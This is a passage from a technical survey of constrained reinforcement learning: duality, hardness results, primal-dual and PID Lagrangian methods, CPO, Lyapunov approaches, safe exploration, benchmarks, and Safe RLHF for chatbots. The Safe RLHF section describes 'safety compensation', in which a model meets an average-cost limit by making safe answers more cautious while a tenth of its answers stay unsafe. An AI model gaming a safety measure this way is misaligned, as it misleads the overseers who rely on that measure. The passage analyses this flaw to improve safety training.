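The proof uses the fact that the best return is a concave function of the limit. To see why it is concave, suppose we have an optimal policy for each of two limits. The average of their occupancy measures satisfies the flow equations, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's return is the average of the two returns, and it meets the average of the two limits. Because the function is concave, each point on its curve has a tangent line that the curve lies on or below. The slope of the tangent at d is the optimal λ. For the driver, the curve is 4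 + 6d for limits up to 1, with slope 6.

Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural network policies. If the network can match any policy to within ε in every state, it can match any occupancy measure to within ε/(1 − γ). This guarantee weakens quickly as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1, which is half the largest possible difference between two occupancy measures.

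The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) contains an example in which the agent knows only a range for a transition probability and plans for the worst case. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to one value. Different policies can have different worst cases, so the step of averaging two occupancy measures no longer works.

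### The difficulty of avoiding randomness

Random policies are sometimes unacceptable. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees, which makes the company's decisions hard to explain or account for. Restricting the agent to deterministic policies can greatly reduce the reward it earns and makes the best policy much harder to compute.

Feinberg proved in 2000 that checking whether a deterministic policy exists that satisfies a set of limits is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one. A polynomial-time algorithm remains practical for much larger problems than one whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

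The proof, as Szepesvári presents it, starts from the problem of deciding whether a round trip through N towns joined by one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. The towns become states, the roads become actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves its home town. A deterministic policy that comes home every m steps has a return of 1/(1 − γᵐ). Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can force the return to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ), which only a complete tour achieves. With four towns and γ = 0.5, the required return is 16/15, whereas a loop through three towns gives 8/7. A fast test for feasibility would therefore solve the round-trip problem quickly too.

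A random policy can reach 16/15 without completing a tour, for example by mixing a three-town loop with a route that never returns home. This is why the linear program can be fast. McMahan and Szepesvári report results showing that other changes to the problem remove that advantage.

| Policies allowed | Limits | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Expected costs with one discount factor | Polynomial time, by linear programming |
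| Deterministic | One expected cost | NP-hard to find the best policy |
| Deterministic | Two or more expected costs | NP-hard to find any feasible policy |
| Random | Chance, almost-sure or anytime | NP-hard |
| Random | Expected costs with different discount factors | NP-hard to check feasibility |

With a single constraint on expected cost, it is easy to check whether a feasible policy exists, even among deterministic policies. The designer solves an ordinary MDP to minimise that cost and compares the minimum with the limit.

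McMahan shows that relaxing the limits slightly makes many of the hard cases tractable. For any chosen ε > 0, his algorithm either returns a policy that earns at least as much as the best feasible one and exceeds each limit by at most ε, or correctly reports that no feasible policy exists. It runs in polynomial time when the number of limits is fixed. It handles expected, chance, almost-sure and anytime limits, in any combination, and is the first polynomial-time approximation for chance limits. One of his examples is a self-driving vehicle that must never run out of fuel, must keep its average carbon dioxide emissions within a limit, and may exceed a limit on wear only with small probability.

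The algorithm uses the budgets described above, but dividing a budget among the possible next states is hard because it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. McMahan handles the next states one at a time and rounds the running total of cost up to a multiple of a small unit. A smaller unit makes the answer more accurate but increases the running time. If the state is continuous, the return may also fall short by ε.

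If a limit allows no excess, a designer can subtract ε from it before running the algorithm. The policy then stays within the true limit, but its return is guaranteed only relative to the best policy for the lowered limit. That best policy can earn much less than the best policy for the true limit, as happened when the driver's anytime budget fell slightly.

### Whether a penalty can replace the constraint

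Even with a zero duality gap, subtracting λg from the reward at the optimal λ and solving the resulting ordinary MDP can return a policy that violates the constraint. In the driver's case, the penalised reward of the fast road at λ = 6 is 10 − 6 = 4, the same as for the safe road. Every mixture of the two is then equally good, including always taking the fast road, which is infeasible. At λ = 5.9 the driver should always take the fast road, and at λ = 6.1 never, so no fixed penalty makes the 25% policy the only best one.

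Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the assumption that solving the penalised MDP with the right λ also solves the CMDP. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so solving the penalised MDP can return the wrong policy if every deterministic policy is infeasible or suboptimal in the CMDP. He compares this to playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time. Every reply has the same expected winnings, but only the even mixture is safe if the opponent adapts.

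*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that every optimal policy of the CMDP also maximises the penalised reward at the optimal λ, but other policies may do so too. If there is only one maximiser, maximising the penalised reward at that λ solves the CMDP.

When it fails, a slightly higher penalty restores feasibility but reduces the reward. Sam loses about 5% by accepting a penalty of 3 and always relaxing, and the driver loses 27% by always taking the safe road. Whether such losses matter depends on the application, and many designers might accept Sam's loss to avoid randomising.

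A penalty can still fail when randomness is ruled out. Suppose there is a third road with reward 5 and cost 0.2. A driver who has to commit to one road should take it, since it is within the limit and has a higher reward than the safe road. But its penalised reward, 5 − 0.2λ, is below the fast road's for every λ under 6.25 and below the safe road's for every λ above 5, so no value of λ makes it the best choice.

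Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which fixed weights fail more completely. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. The agent can solve the problem by choosing each move with a fair coin toss, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

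Now replace the two requirements with rewards. The base is worth 1 per step and the sites are worth λ₁ and λ₂.

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two sites.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent should stay at that site for ever.
- If both weights equal 1, every policy is optimal, so the reward gives the agent no guidance at all.

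Their solution makes λ part of the state. During training, the agent learns a policy π(a|s,λ) that maximises the penalised reward for each value of λ. When the agent then acts, λ rises while a requirement is unmet and falls while the requirement is more than met. Suppose the lorry driver's λ starts at 0 and changes after each trip by the cost minus the limit. It rises by 0.75 after a fast trip and falls by 0.25 after a safe one. If the driver takes the fast road whenever λ is at most 6, the first nine trips are all fast. After that, three safe trips follow each fast one, and the long-run average cost is 0.25.

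Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent acting this way meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward is close to the optimum when the changes in λ are small. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some policy meets every requirement by some margin, and that the estimates of how well the current policy meets the requirements are unbiased. In a simulated area with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

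The guarantee applies to the agent's behaviour over time and does not produce a single optimal policy. The agent keeps switching between policies, each of which may violate a requirement on its own, and uses λ to keep track of the shortfall. A long-run average also allows bad stretches, such as the driver's nine fast trips in a row.

### Constraints and the reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Szepesvári concludes that this hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints, because a CMDP cannot in general be turned into an MDP with the same states and actions. He still considers single-reward methods useful, because an algorithm can apply them repeatedly while readjusting the weights.

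*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reaches a compatible result for the wider class of problems whose goal is a convex function of the occupancy measure. A stationary reward cannot in general express these goals, but the paper recasts the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. The title's claim therefore holds only if the reward can change, as it does in the method with λ in the state.

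In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward that depends only on the current step to express a task. They cover multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. Most tasks in each class fail the conditions. The results don't show whether a reward that depends on the whole history could express these tasks.

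For limits on expected cost, it would not. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories. It shows that some reward on single steps, with a discount factor that depends on the step, represents the ranking exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and they alone are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. The fifth requires that adding the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

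A limit on expected cost breaks two of those four. One is independence, which requires that if A is better than B, mixing each with the same share of a third option C leaves the order unchanged. With a limit of 0.25, the safe road is better than the fast road because the fast road is infeasible. The order reverses when each is mixed with a 75% chance of the safe road. The first mixture is still the safe road, with a return of 4, while the second takes the fast road a quarter of the time, which is feasible and returns 5.5. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the same reversal in a small environment with two actions.

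Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. In the driver's case, A is the 25% policy, B is the safe road and C is the fast road. A alone is better than B, but adding any chance of C breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. This supports Bowling and colleagues' conclusion, although their own example for this axiom mistakenly treats an option as infeasible when its listed payoffs satisfy the constraint.

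An almost-sure limit conflicts with less of expected utility theory. One can rank policies by their probability of exceeding the limit and use reward only to break ties. This ranking satisfies the independence axiom and violates only the continuity axiom, which is consistent with Sauté RL needing an infinite penalty for an exact solution.

Whether breaking independence counts against a constraint depends on where the limit comes from. If each complaint does the same harm, a limit on the average is an odd way to express that harm, because it treats complaints as harmless up to an average of 0.25 and unacceptable beyond that. A penalty equal to the harm would describe the goal better. But if the limit comes from a regulator or a doctor, the driver or Sam may have no figure for the harm, and then the limit is the only part of the goal that anyone has specified.

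## Learning to satisfy constraints in an unknown environment

Solving a CMDP by linear programming requires a known model. A learning agent starts without one, so it usually cannot tell whether a policy is feasible until it has tried the policy and measured its constraint costs.

How much constraint violations during training matter depends on where the agent learns. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) distinguishes two settings. In the more common one, the agent trains in a simulator, and violations count only after deployment. In the other, it learns in the real environment, and every policy it tries must stay within the limit. Most CMDP algorithms guarantee only that the final policy is safe.

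### Learning the price of a cost

Primal-dual learning searches for the policy and the multiplier λ at the same time. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and estimates the cost J_g(π).
2. It updates the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_g(π) − d)).
3. It improves the policy, using r − λg as the reward.

The learning rate η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. Kushwaha and colleagues derive the update from the dual function D(λ), whose slope at λ is d − J_g(π), where π is the best policy for that λ. The update therefore moves λ downhill on D, towards the value that gives the lowest bound.

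In the lorry driver example with the limit of 0.25, suppose η = 1, λ starts at 0, and the driver immediately finds the best road for each value of λ, choosing the safe road in a tie. Each fast-road policy adds 0.75 to λ. The first eight policies all take the fast road, which raises λ to 6. After that, λ cycles through four values.

| λ | Best road | Cost minus limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Safe (tie) | −0.25 | 5.75 |
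| 5.75 | Fast | +0.75 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | Safe | −0.25 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | Safe | −0.25 | 6.0 |

One policy in four takes the fast road, as when λ was part of the driver's state, so the average cost is 0.25 and the average return is 5.5. But here the aim is to learn a single policy to keep, and none of the four is optimal. Whenever training stops, the driver is left with a policy that either breaks the limit or never uses the fast road. Drawing one of the last four policies at random gives the right averages across possible draws, but not for the policy actually drawn, as with Sam's one-off choice between two policies.

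Changing η does not remove the cycle. With η = 0.1, the driver goes through 80 fast-road policies before λ reaches 6. With η = 10, a single fast-road policy raises λ to 7.5. But λ then swings between 5 and 12.5, and one policy in four still takes the fast road.

A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually than this driver. Proofs that primal-dual learning converges have assumed that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that many successive policies may therefore break the limit during training before the penalty takes full effect.

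### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues explain the swings using control engineering. The multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. It rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit, and it then pushes the cost well below. The multiplier lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

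The lorry driver's problem is simple enough to show this exactly. Let the share p of fast trips change gradually, at a speed equal to the slope of the Lagrangian, 6 − λ, while λ changes at speed α(p − 0.25). Combining the two gives

d²p/dt² = −α(p − 0.25)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with no friction, so p oscillates around 25% forever unless it reaches 0 or 1. In the general version, which Platt and Barr published in 1988, friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The driver's problem has no friction because return and cost are both linear in p.

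Now add a term β(p − 0.25) to λ, so that the price also responds to the current violation. The equation becomes

d²p/dt² = −α(p − 0.25) − β dp/dt

The new term damps the oscillations, so p settles at 25% and λ at 6. The driver ends up following the optimal policy instead of cycling around it and matching it only on average.

Stooke and colleagues use this term together with one that anticipates violations. The combination is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. At each round it computes the violation Δ = J_g(π) − d and the increase ∂ in cost since the last round, which counts as zero if the cost fell. Then

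I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The three constants K set the strength of each response. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary primal-dual update. The derivative term raises the Lagrange multiplier when the cost is rising quickly, even if the cost is still below the limit.

They tested the method in Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. Its robots range from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, with hazards placed at random, often between the robot and its goal. Touching a hazard adds cost but does not necessarily slow the robot down, so an agent that ignores cost can earn more reward.

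Ordinary primal-dual learning overshot or oscillated in most of the tasks. In one Doggo task with a cost limit of 50, Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with four training runs per setting. When the multiplier changed slowly, the cost swung widely. Faster changes removed the swings but reduced the return, because λ jumped between extremes and interrupted learning. Adding the proportional term removed most of the swings over a wide range of K_I while keeping returns fairly high. In another Doggo task, the derivative term removed the overshoot that remained.

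The constants still need tuning, which Stooke and colleagues did by hand. The right values depend on the scale of the reward. If all the driver's rewards were ten times larger, the optimal λ would be 60 instead of 6, and a controller with the same constants would respond too weakly. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost part of each policy update to the same size as the reward part. Learning curves were then nearly identical in tests with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

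### Limiting each update

Primal-dual learning carries λ over from one round to the next, so the price may be out of date when the policy changes. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, solve a small constrained problem afresh at every update instead. Their algorithm, CPO, uses the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. A_g(s,a) is the same quantity for cost. Starting from the current policy π_k, the algorithm looks for a new policy π that will

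- maximise E[A(s,a)],
- subject to J_g(π_k) + E[A_g(s,a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d,
- with an average KL divergence between π and π_k of at most δ.

In both averages, the states come from π_k and the actions from π, so the agent can estimate the averages from data it has already collected. The estimates do not account for π also visiting different states, so they are reliable only when π is close to π_k. The third condition keeps it close. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the policies within δ of π_k form the trust region.

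For the driver, suppose for simplicity that each update can change p by at most 0.1. Starting from the safe road, p goes to 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.25, where it stops. The estimates are exact here because there is only one decision, so none of these policies breaks the limit. If the driver starts by always taking the fast road, a single update can't reach a feasible policy at first. CPO then uses a recovery step that only reduces cost, and p falls by 0.1 at a time until one update can reach 0.25.

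With more than one decision, the new policy can go over the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that its cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_g / (1 − γ)²

where ε_g is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where that average is largest. The bound is loose for typical discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the excess could be as much as 1,400ε_g. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε_g is below about 0.07. They also derive a stricter update that would never break the limit if it started from a feasible policy, but it would take very small steps when γ is close to 1.

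In practice, CPO uses linear approximations of the return and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. It then shortens the step if the sampled estimates violate a constraint. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by raising the cost in states where a learned model predicts that the agent may soon enter an unsafe state.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" trained a point, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. The point and the four-legged robot also learned to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Each result averages 5 or 10 training runs. The paper's algorithm, CPO, brought the cost almost directly to the limit. Primal-dual learning with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it earlier in training. In one task, the four-legged robot trained with primal-dual learning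 stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in the point tasks but could greatly reduce the return. In most tasks, the comparison used the quantity CPO limited, which was the cost raised by a safety margin.

The same experiments show how hard it is to choose a fixed penalty. In the circle task, the four-legged robot incurred very large costs with a penalty coefficient of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a coefficient of 5.

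CPO's advantage over primal-dual learning did not hold in Safety Gym. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the 2019 Safety Gym comparison. Achiam co-wrote both that comparison and the CPO study, so a preference for one method is unlikely to explain the difference, which more probably comes from the tasks or the settings.

Later algorithms change how the policy update handles the limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) splits the update into two steps, first improving the return within the trust region and then moving to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. *CSPO* (2026) describes a 2025 method called C-TRPO that builds the limit into the measure of distance between policies, making updates near the limit cautious but stable.

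### A cost allowance for every state

CPO checks one total for the whole policy. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, convert the limit into a separate condition in each state. They start from a baseline policy π_B that is known to be feasible, and they give each state s an allowance L(s), called a Lyapunov function. In control theory, such functions track the energy that a system gradually loses. Here L tracks the cost the agent may still incur, and it has to satisfy

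L(s₀) ≤ d

Σₐ π_B(a|s) [ g(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) L(s′) ] ≤ L(s) for every s

where s₀ is the starting state and L is zero once the episode ends. Costs are not discounted. The second line requires the cost now plus the average allowance afterwards to fit within the current allowance.

Any policy that satisfies the second line when substituted for π_B is also feasible. Applying the inequality repeatedly, from s₀ to the end of the episode, shows that the policy's expected total cost is at most L(s₀), which is at most d. The agent can therefore search these policies, one state at a time, for the highest return and use the result as its next baseline.

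For the driver who has a choice of roads on only half the days, the safe road can serve as the baseline. Allowances of zero everywhere then satisfy both conditions but permit only the safe road. Allowances of 0.25 in the morning and 0.5 at the fork match the budgets in McMahan's method and permit the optimal plan.

The allowances therefore determine how much return the agent gives up for safety. Chow and colleagues compute them with a linear program. They prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one if the baseline is close enough to it, but their condition is very strict. If episodes last up to 100 steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, and the baseline's expected total cost is 10 below the limit, then the optimal policy can shift at most 0.05% of the baseline's probability between actions in any state. The proof that every permitted policy is feasible does not need this condition.

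In an unknown environment the agent has to estimate these quantities, and errors can still cause it to violate the constraints. Chow and colleagues developed versions for this case, including one based on Q-learning. They report that these balance return and constraint satisfaction better than common alternatives on a two-dimensional planning task. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the approach to continuous actions, either by adjusting the policy's parameters or by adding a final layer that corrects each action. Stooke and colleagues describe the approach's gains over Lagrangian methods as mixed and note that it takes considerable work to implement.

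### Counting violations during training

Comparing these methods requires a measure of how far an agent goes over the limit while it learns. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use two. After K episodes, with policy πₖ in episode k, they are

signed violation = Σₖ ( J_g(πₖ) − d )

violation without cancellation = Σₖ max(0, J_g(πₖ) − d)

In the signed sum, the amount by which one policy is under the limit offsets the amount by which an earlier policy was over it. Regret, the reward lost while learning, has the same two versions. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more reward than the best feasible policy, which makes its regret negative.

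The difference is large for the lorry driver. One turn of the primal-dual cycle adds the following amounts.

| Measure | Fast-road policy | Three safe-road policies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed violation | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Violation without cancellation | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Signed regret | −4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Regret without cancellation | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The driver is learning perfectly according to the signed measures, but without cancellation the violation after 1,000 turns is 750 and still growing at the same rate. Cancellation may be reasonable if the village only cares about the yearly number of complaints. It makes no sense for a hospital, because a cautious dose on Tuesday does not help the patient who received an overdose on Monday.

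Efroni and colleagues studied learning in environments with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length. One of their algorithms, OptCMDP, keeps a range of models that are consistent with the data so far. Before each episode, it solves a linear program to find the best policy under the most favourable of these models. They prove that, with high probability, regret and constraint violation both grow at most roughly in proportion to √K, where K is the number of episodes, even when good episodes are not allowed to offset bad ones. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore only about doubles the bound on total violation, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero.

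They could prove such bounds for their two algorithms based on Lagrange multipliers only for the signed sums, and in 2020 they left open whether stronger guarantees were possible. The driver's cycle rules out stronger guarantees for the simplest kind of primal-dual learning. If every policy takes only one road, a quarter of the policies must take the fast road in the long run for the average to meet the limit, whatever η is. Stronger guarantees would need an algorithm whose individual policies approach the 25% mixture, as those of the damped version do.

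A bound of √K still allows the total violation to keep growing. The agent also tends to exceed the limit early, because it treats actions it has little data on as if they added little toward the limit.

### Learning without going over the limit

An agent that knows nothing about costs cannot rule out a violation, because the first action it tries may exceed the cost limit. Results with zero violation therefore assume some prior knowledge. A common assumption is that the agent knows a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose cost is below the limit by some margin.

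Suppose the lorry driver knows that the safe road has zero cost and that no trip can have a cost above 1, but has never tried the fast road. Taking the fast road on 25% of trips is feasible whatever its cost. If experience shows that its average cost is at most 0.5, the driver can raise the share to 50%. But if the safe road had a cost of 0.25, the driver would have no margin for experiments and could never safely try the fast road.

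In 2020, Zheng and Ratliff used a safe starting policy to guarantee, with high probability, that every policy during learning satisfies the constraints. According to Efroni and colleagues, this method learns the rewards and costs but needs to know the transition probabilities. It also assumes that the MDP is ergodic, which broadly means that the agent can always get back to any state. They consider these requirements too strong for practical use. They also say that methods that first build up a margin by following a safe policy, then use it to explore, are too cautious to perform well.

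AlwaysSafe, the algorithm of Simão and colleagues, instead assumes that the agent has a simplified model of everything that affects cost, but does not know the rewards or the rest of the environment. A delivery robot's model could include the position of the stairs but not the delivery location. The model can merge two states if each action has the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each merged state.

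One test problem has two situations. The agent is in the first with probability 0.9 and in the second with probability 0.1, and it chooses between an action with cost 1 and an action with cost 0. The action with cost 1 earns a reward of 1 in the first situation, and the action with cost 0 earns a reward of 1 in the second. The limit on expected cost is 0.1. The simplified model merges the two situations because each action has the same cost in both.

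An agent that follows the simplified model takes the costly action 10% of the time in either situation. This policy is certain to be feasible and returns 0.18. The best policy takes the costly action only in the first situation, 11.1% of the time, and returns 0.2. But to calculate the 11.1%, the agent has to know how often the first situation occurs. If it optimistically assumes 80% when the true frequency is 90%, it takes the costly action 12.5% of the time there, and the expected cost is 0.1125, above the limit.

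AlwaysSafe therefore computes a detailed policy and checks its cost under the worst model that is consistent with the data. If that cost is too high, the strongest version of the algorithm lowers the limit and tries again. If no detailed policy passes, it uses the simplified one. Simão and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every policy used during learning has an expected cost within the limit, though the cost of a single episode can still exceed it.

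They tested AlwaysSafe on three small problems, averaging 100 runs of each. No version exceeded the cost limit. In the two problems where detailed and simplified policies differ, only the version that lowers the limit reached the best possible return. In the third, an agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff, and OptCMDP violated the constraint for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe also lost less reward there, because the costs kept it away from the cliff. However, every part of the state affected cost in that problem, so AlwaysSafe had been given the full transition probabilities, while OptCMDP had to learn them.

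### Benchmark results

These guarantees apply to small problems, while simulated robots have continuous states and need neural networks. Safety-Gymnasium, a larger collection of tasks that Ji and colleagues published in 2023, has largely replaced Safety Gym. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared their algorithm, FCPO, with four others on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

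FCPO combines a trust region with a penalty on the estimated excess over the limit, σ max(0, J_g(π) − d). Unlike CPO's optimization problem, FCPO's has a solution even when no policy in the trust region is feasible. The driver's objective would be 4 + 6p − σ max(0, p − 0.25). Any σ above 6 makes 25% the unique optimal share, which a fixed penalty on every unit of cost could not do. The penalty applies to the policy's average cost, so it cannot be written as an ordinary reward for each trip.

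Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the average return of FCPO, CPO and the PID method in later tests, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | CPO | PID multiplier | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | 87.0 (15.0) | 86.6 (46.9) | 96.2 (13.7) |
| Car, circle | 37.3 (64.7) | 35.6 (35.0) | 38.7 (16.1) |
| Point, goal | 20.0 (26.5) | 9.4 (28.6) | 21.3 (29.8) |
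| Car, goal | 22.5 (30.3) | 12.2 (24.6) | 24.0 (31.4) |
| Ant | 3,031 (14.3) | 3,271 (30.0) | 3,336 (17.1) |
| Half-cheetah | 1,844 (21.0) | 3,002 (2.2) | 3,053 (5.1) |
| Swimmer | 39.5 (26.7) | 41.3 (23.2) | 147.4 (19.4) |
| Humanoid | 6,388 (0.2) | 6,408 (36.5) | 6,620 (5.9) |

FCPO had the highest return in every task and an average cost within the limit in six of them. CPO met the limit in four tasks, and the PID method, FOCOPS and P3O each met it in three. In both goal tasks, FCPO had the highest cost of the five algorithms, and no algorithm met the limit in the point version. Sun and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the goal tasks to rare rewards and obstacles that change position.

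The PID method did worse here than its original tests suggest. Sun and colleagues report that it overcorrected and swung above and below the limit in the more complex tasks. Stooke and colleagues had tuned the constants by hand for their own tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

The comparison has other weaknesses. It comes from FCPO's own developers, and the figures in the table come from one training seed per algorithm, tested with ten other seeds. CPO and P3O have identical means and standard deviations for the car in the circle task, which is probably a copying error. Results also differed widely between test runs, which the averages don't show. For the point in the circle task, FCPO's cost has a mean of 13.7 and a standard deviation of 23.15. Since costs there cannot be negative, at least one run must have had a cost nearly twice the limit.

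The tests also changed how the agents chose actions. In training they sampled actions from their policies, but in the tests they always took the most probable action. Sun and colleagues say this is why FCPO's return for the point in the circle task was about 47 in training and 96 in the tests. Its cost for the humanoid was about 24 in training and 5.9 in the tests. A driver who takes the fast road on 25% of trips would always take the safe road in such a test, and one who takes the fast road on 60% of trips would always take the fast road. A low cost in these tests is therefore weak evidence that the learned policy itself is within the limit.

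## Where the cost function comes from

The methods described so far take the cost g and the limit d as given. In the lorry driver's case, somebody has already decided that a complaint counts as 1 and that an average of 0.25 per trip is acceptable. A designer can write the cost function by hand, learn it from people's labels or demonstrations, or translate it from a rule in ordinary language.

Designers can write the cost function by hand when harm is easy to detect. Safety Gym's simulator tracks where the hazards are, so a line of code can add a cost whenever the robot touches one. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) applies its safety limit to a cost of this kind and adds scores from a model that interprets images of the scene. Each score applies to the state the agent has just reached, so it may come too late to warn of a violation. The paper reports safety gains without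 anticipation of violations.

Programmers cannot write a rule that determines whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so most work on learned costs concerns language models, where people can read and judge the answers.

### Learning a cost from labels

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety, which conflict when a user asks for help with a crime.

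Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treated the problem as a CMDP instead. The state is the user's prompt plus the answer so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward and the cost arrive when the answer is complete. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also rank answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
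2. A reward model r(x,y) learns from the helpfulness rankings, where x is the prompt and y is the answer.
3. A cost model g(x,y) learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
4. The language model trains on both signals by primal-dual learning, with an adjustable multiplier λ.

The cost model turns differences in cost into probabilities:

P(y is more harmful than y′) = σ(g(x,y) − g(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

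Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cost difference of 2 means an 88% chance that people will rank the higher-cost answer as more harmful. Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the rankings equally well. The safety labels fix the zero point, because the cost model also learns to predict that an answer is unsafe with probability σ(g(x,y)). A positive cost then means the answer is more likely to be unsafe than safe.

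Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, and repeated the procedure three times. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original, by a margin equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another more often when they labeled helpfulness and safety separately. Their agreement was 69% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes the dataset behind this approach, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label. A model of helpfulness alone would therefore have predicted safety poorly.

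Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, and GPT-4 judged the answers from all of them worse than those from the adjustable multiplier. In theory, the right fixed penalty should do as well, because RLHF also penalises KL divergence from the starting model. This makes the best policy for each penalty λ unique, and when λ is optimal, that policy solves the CMDP. The experiment therefore shows only that the right penalty is hard to find by trying a few values.

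### Safe on average

Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint as g(x,y) ≤ 0 for every answer. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, they replaced it with a limit on the average cost. This weakens the constraint considerably, because the negative costs of safe answers can offset the positive costs of unsafe ones.

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, 90 of them at a cost of −1 and 10 at a cost of +5. The average cost is (−90 + 50)/100 = −0.4, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though a tenth of its answers are unsafe. Lowering the limit to −1 might not help, because the model could meet it by lowering the cost of the 90 safe answers from −1 to −2, for example by making polite refusals even more cautious, and leaving the other 10 unchanged.

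Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, replaces the cost with max(0, g(x,y)), so safe answers count as zero instead of offsetting unsafe ones. The average in the example becomes 0.5, over the limit. As with forbidden states, a limit of zero now requires every answer to be safe.

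No policy can be strictly below that limit, so Slater's condition fails and the usual argument for a multiplier no longer applies. RePO instead uses a penalty that can only rise, up to a fixed cap. Every answer contributes its reward to each update, and only unsafe answers add a penalised cost.

The table shows the results for two starting models. GPT-4 and the cost model judged largely different sets of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

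| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
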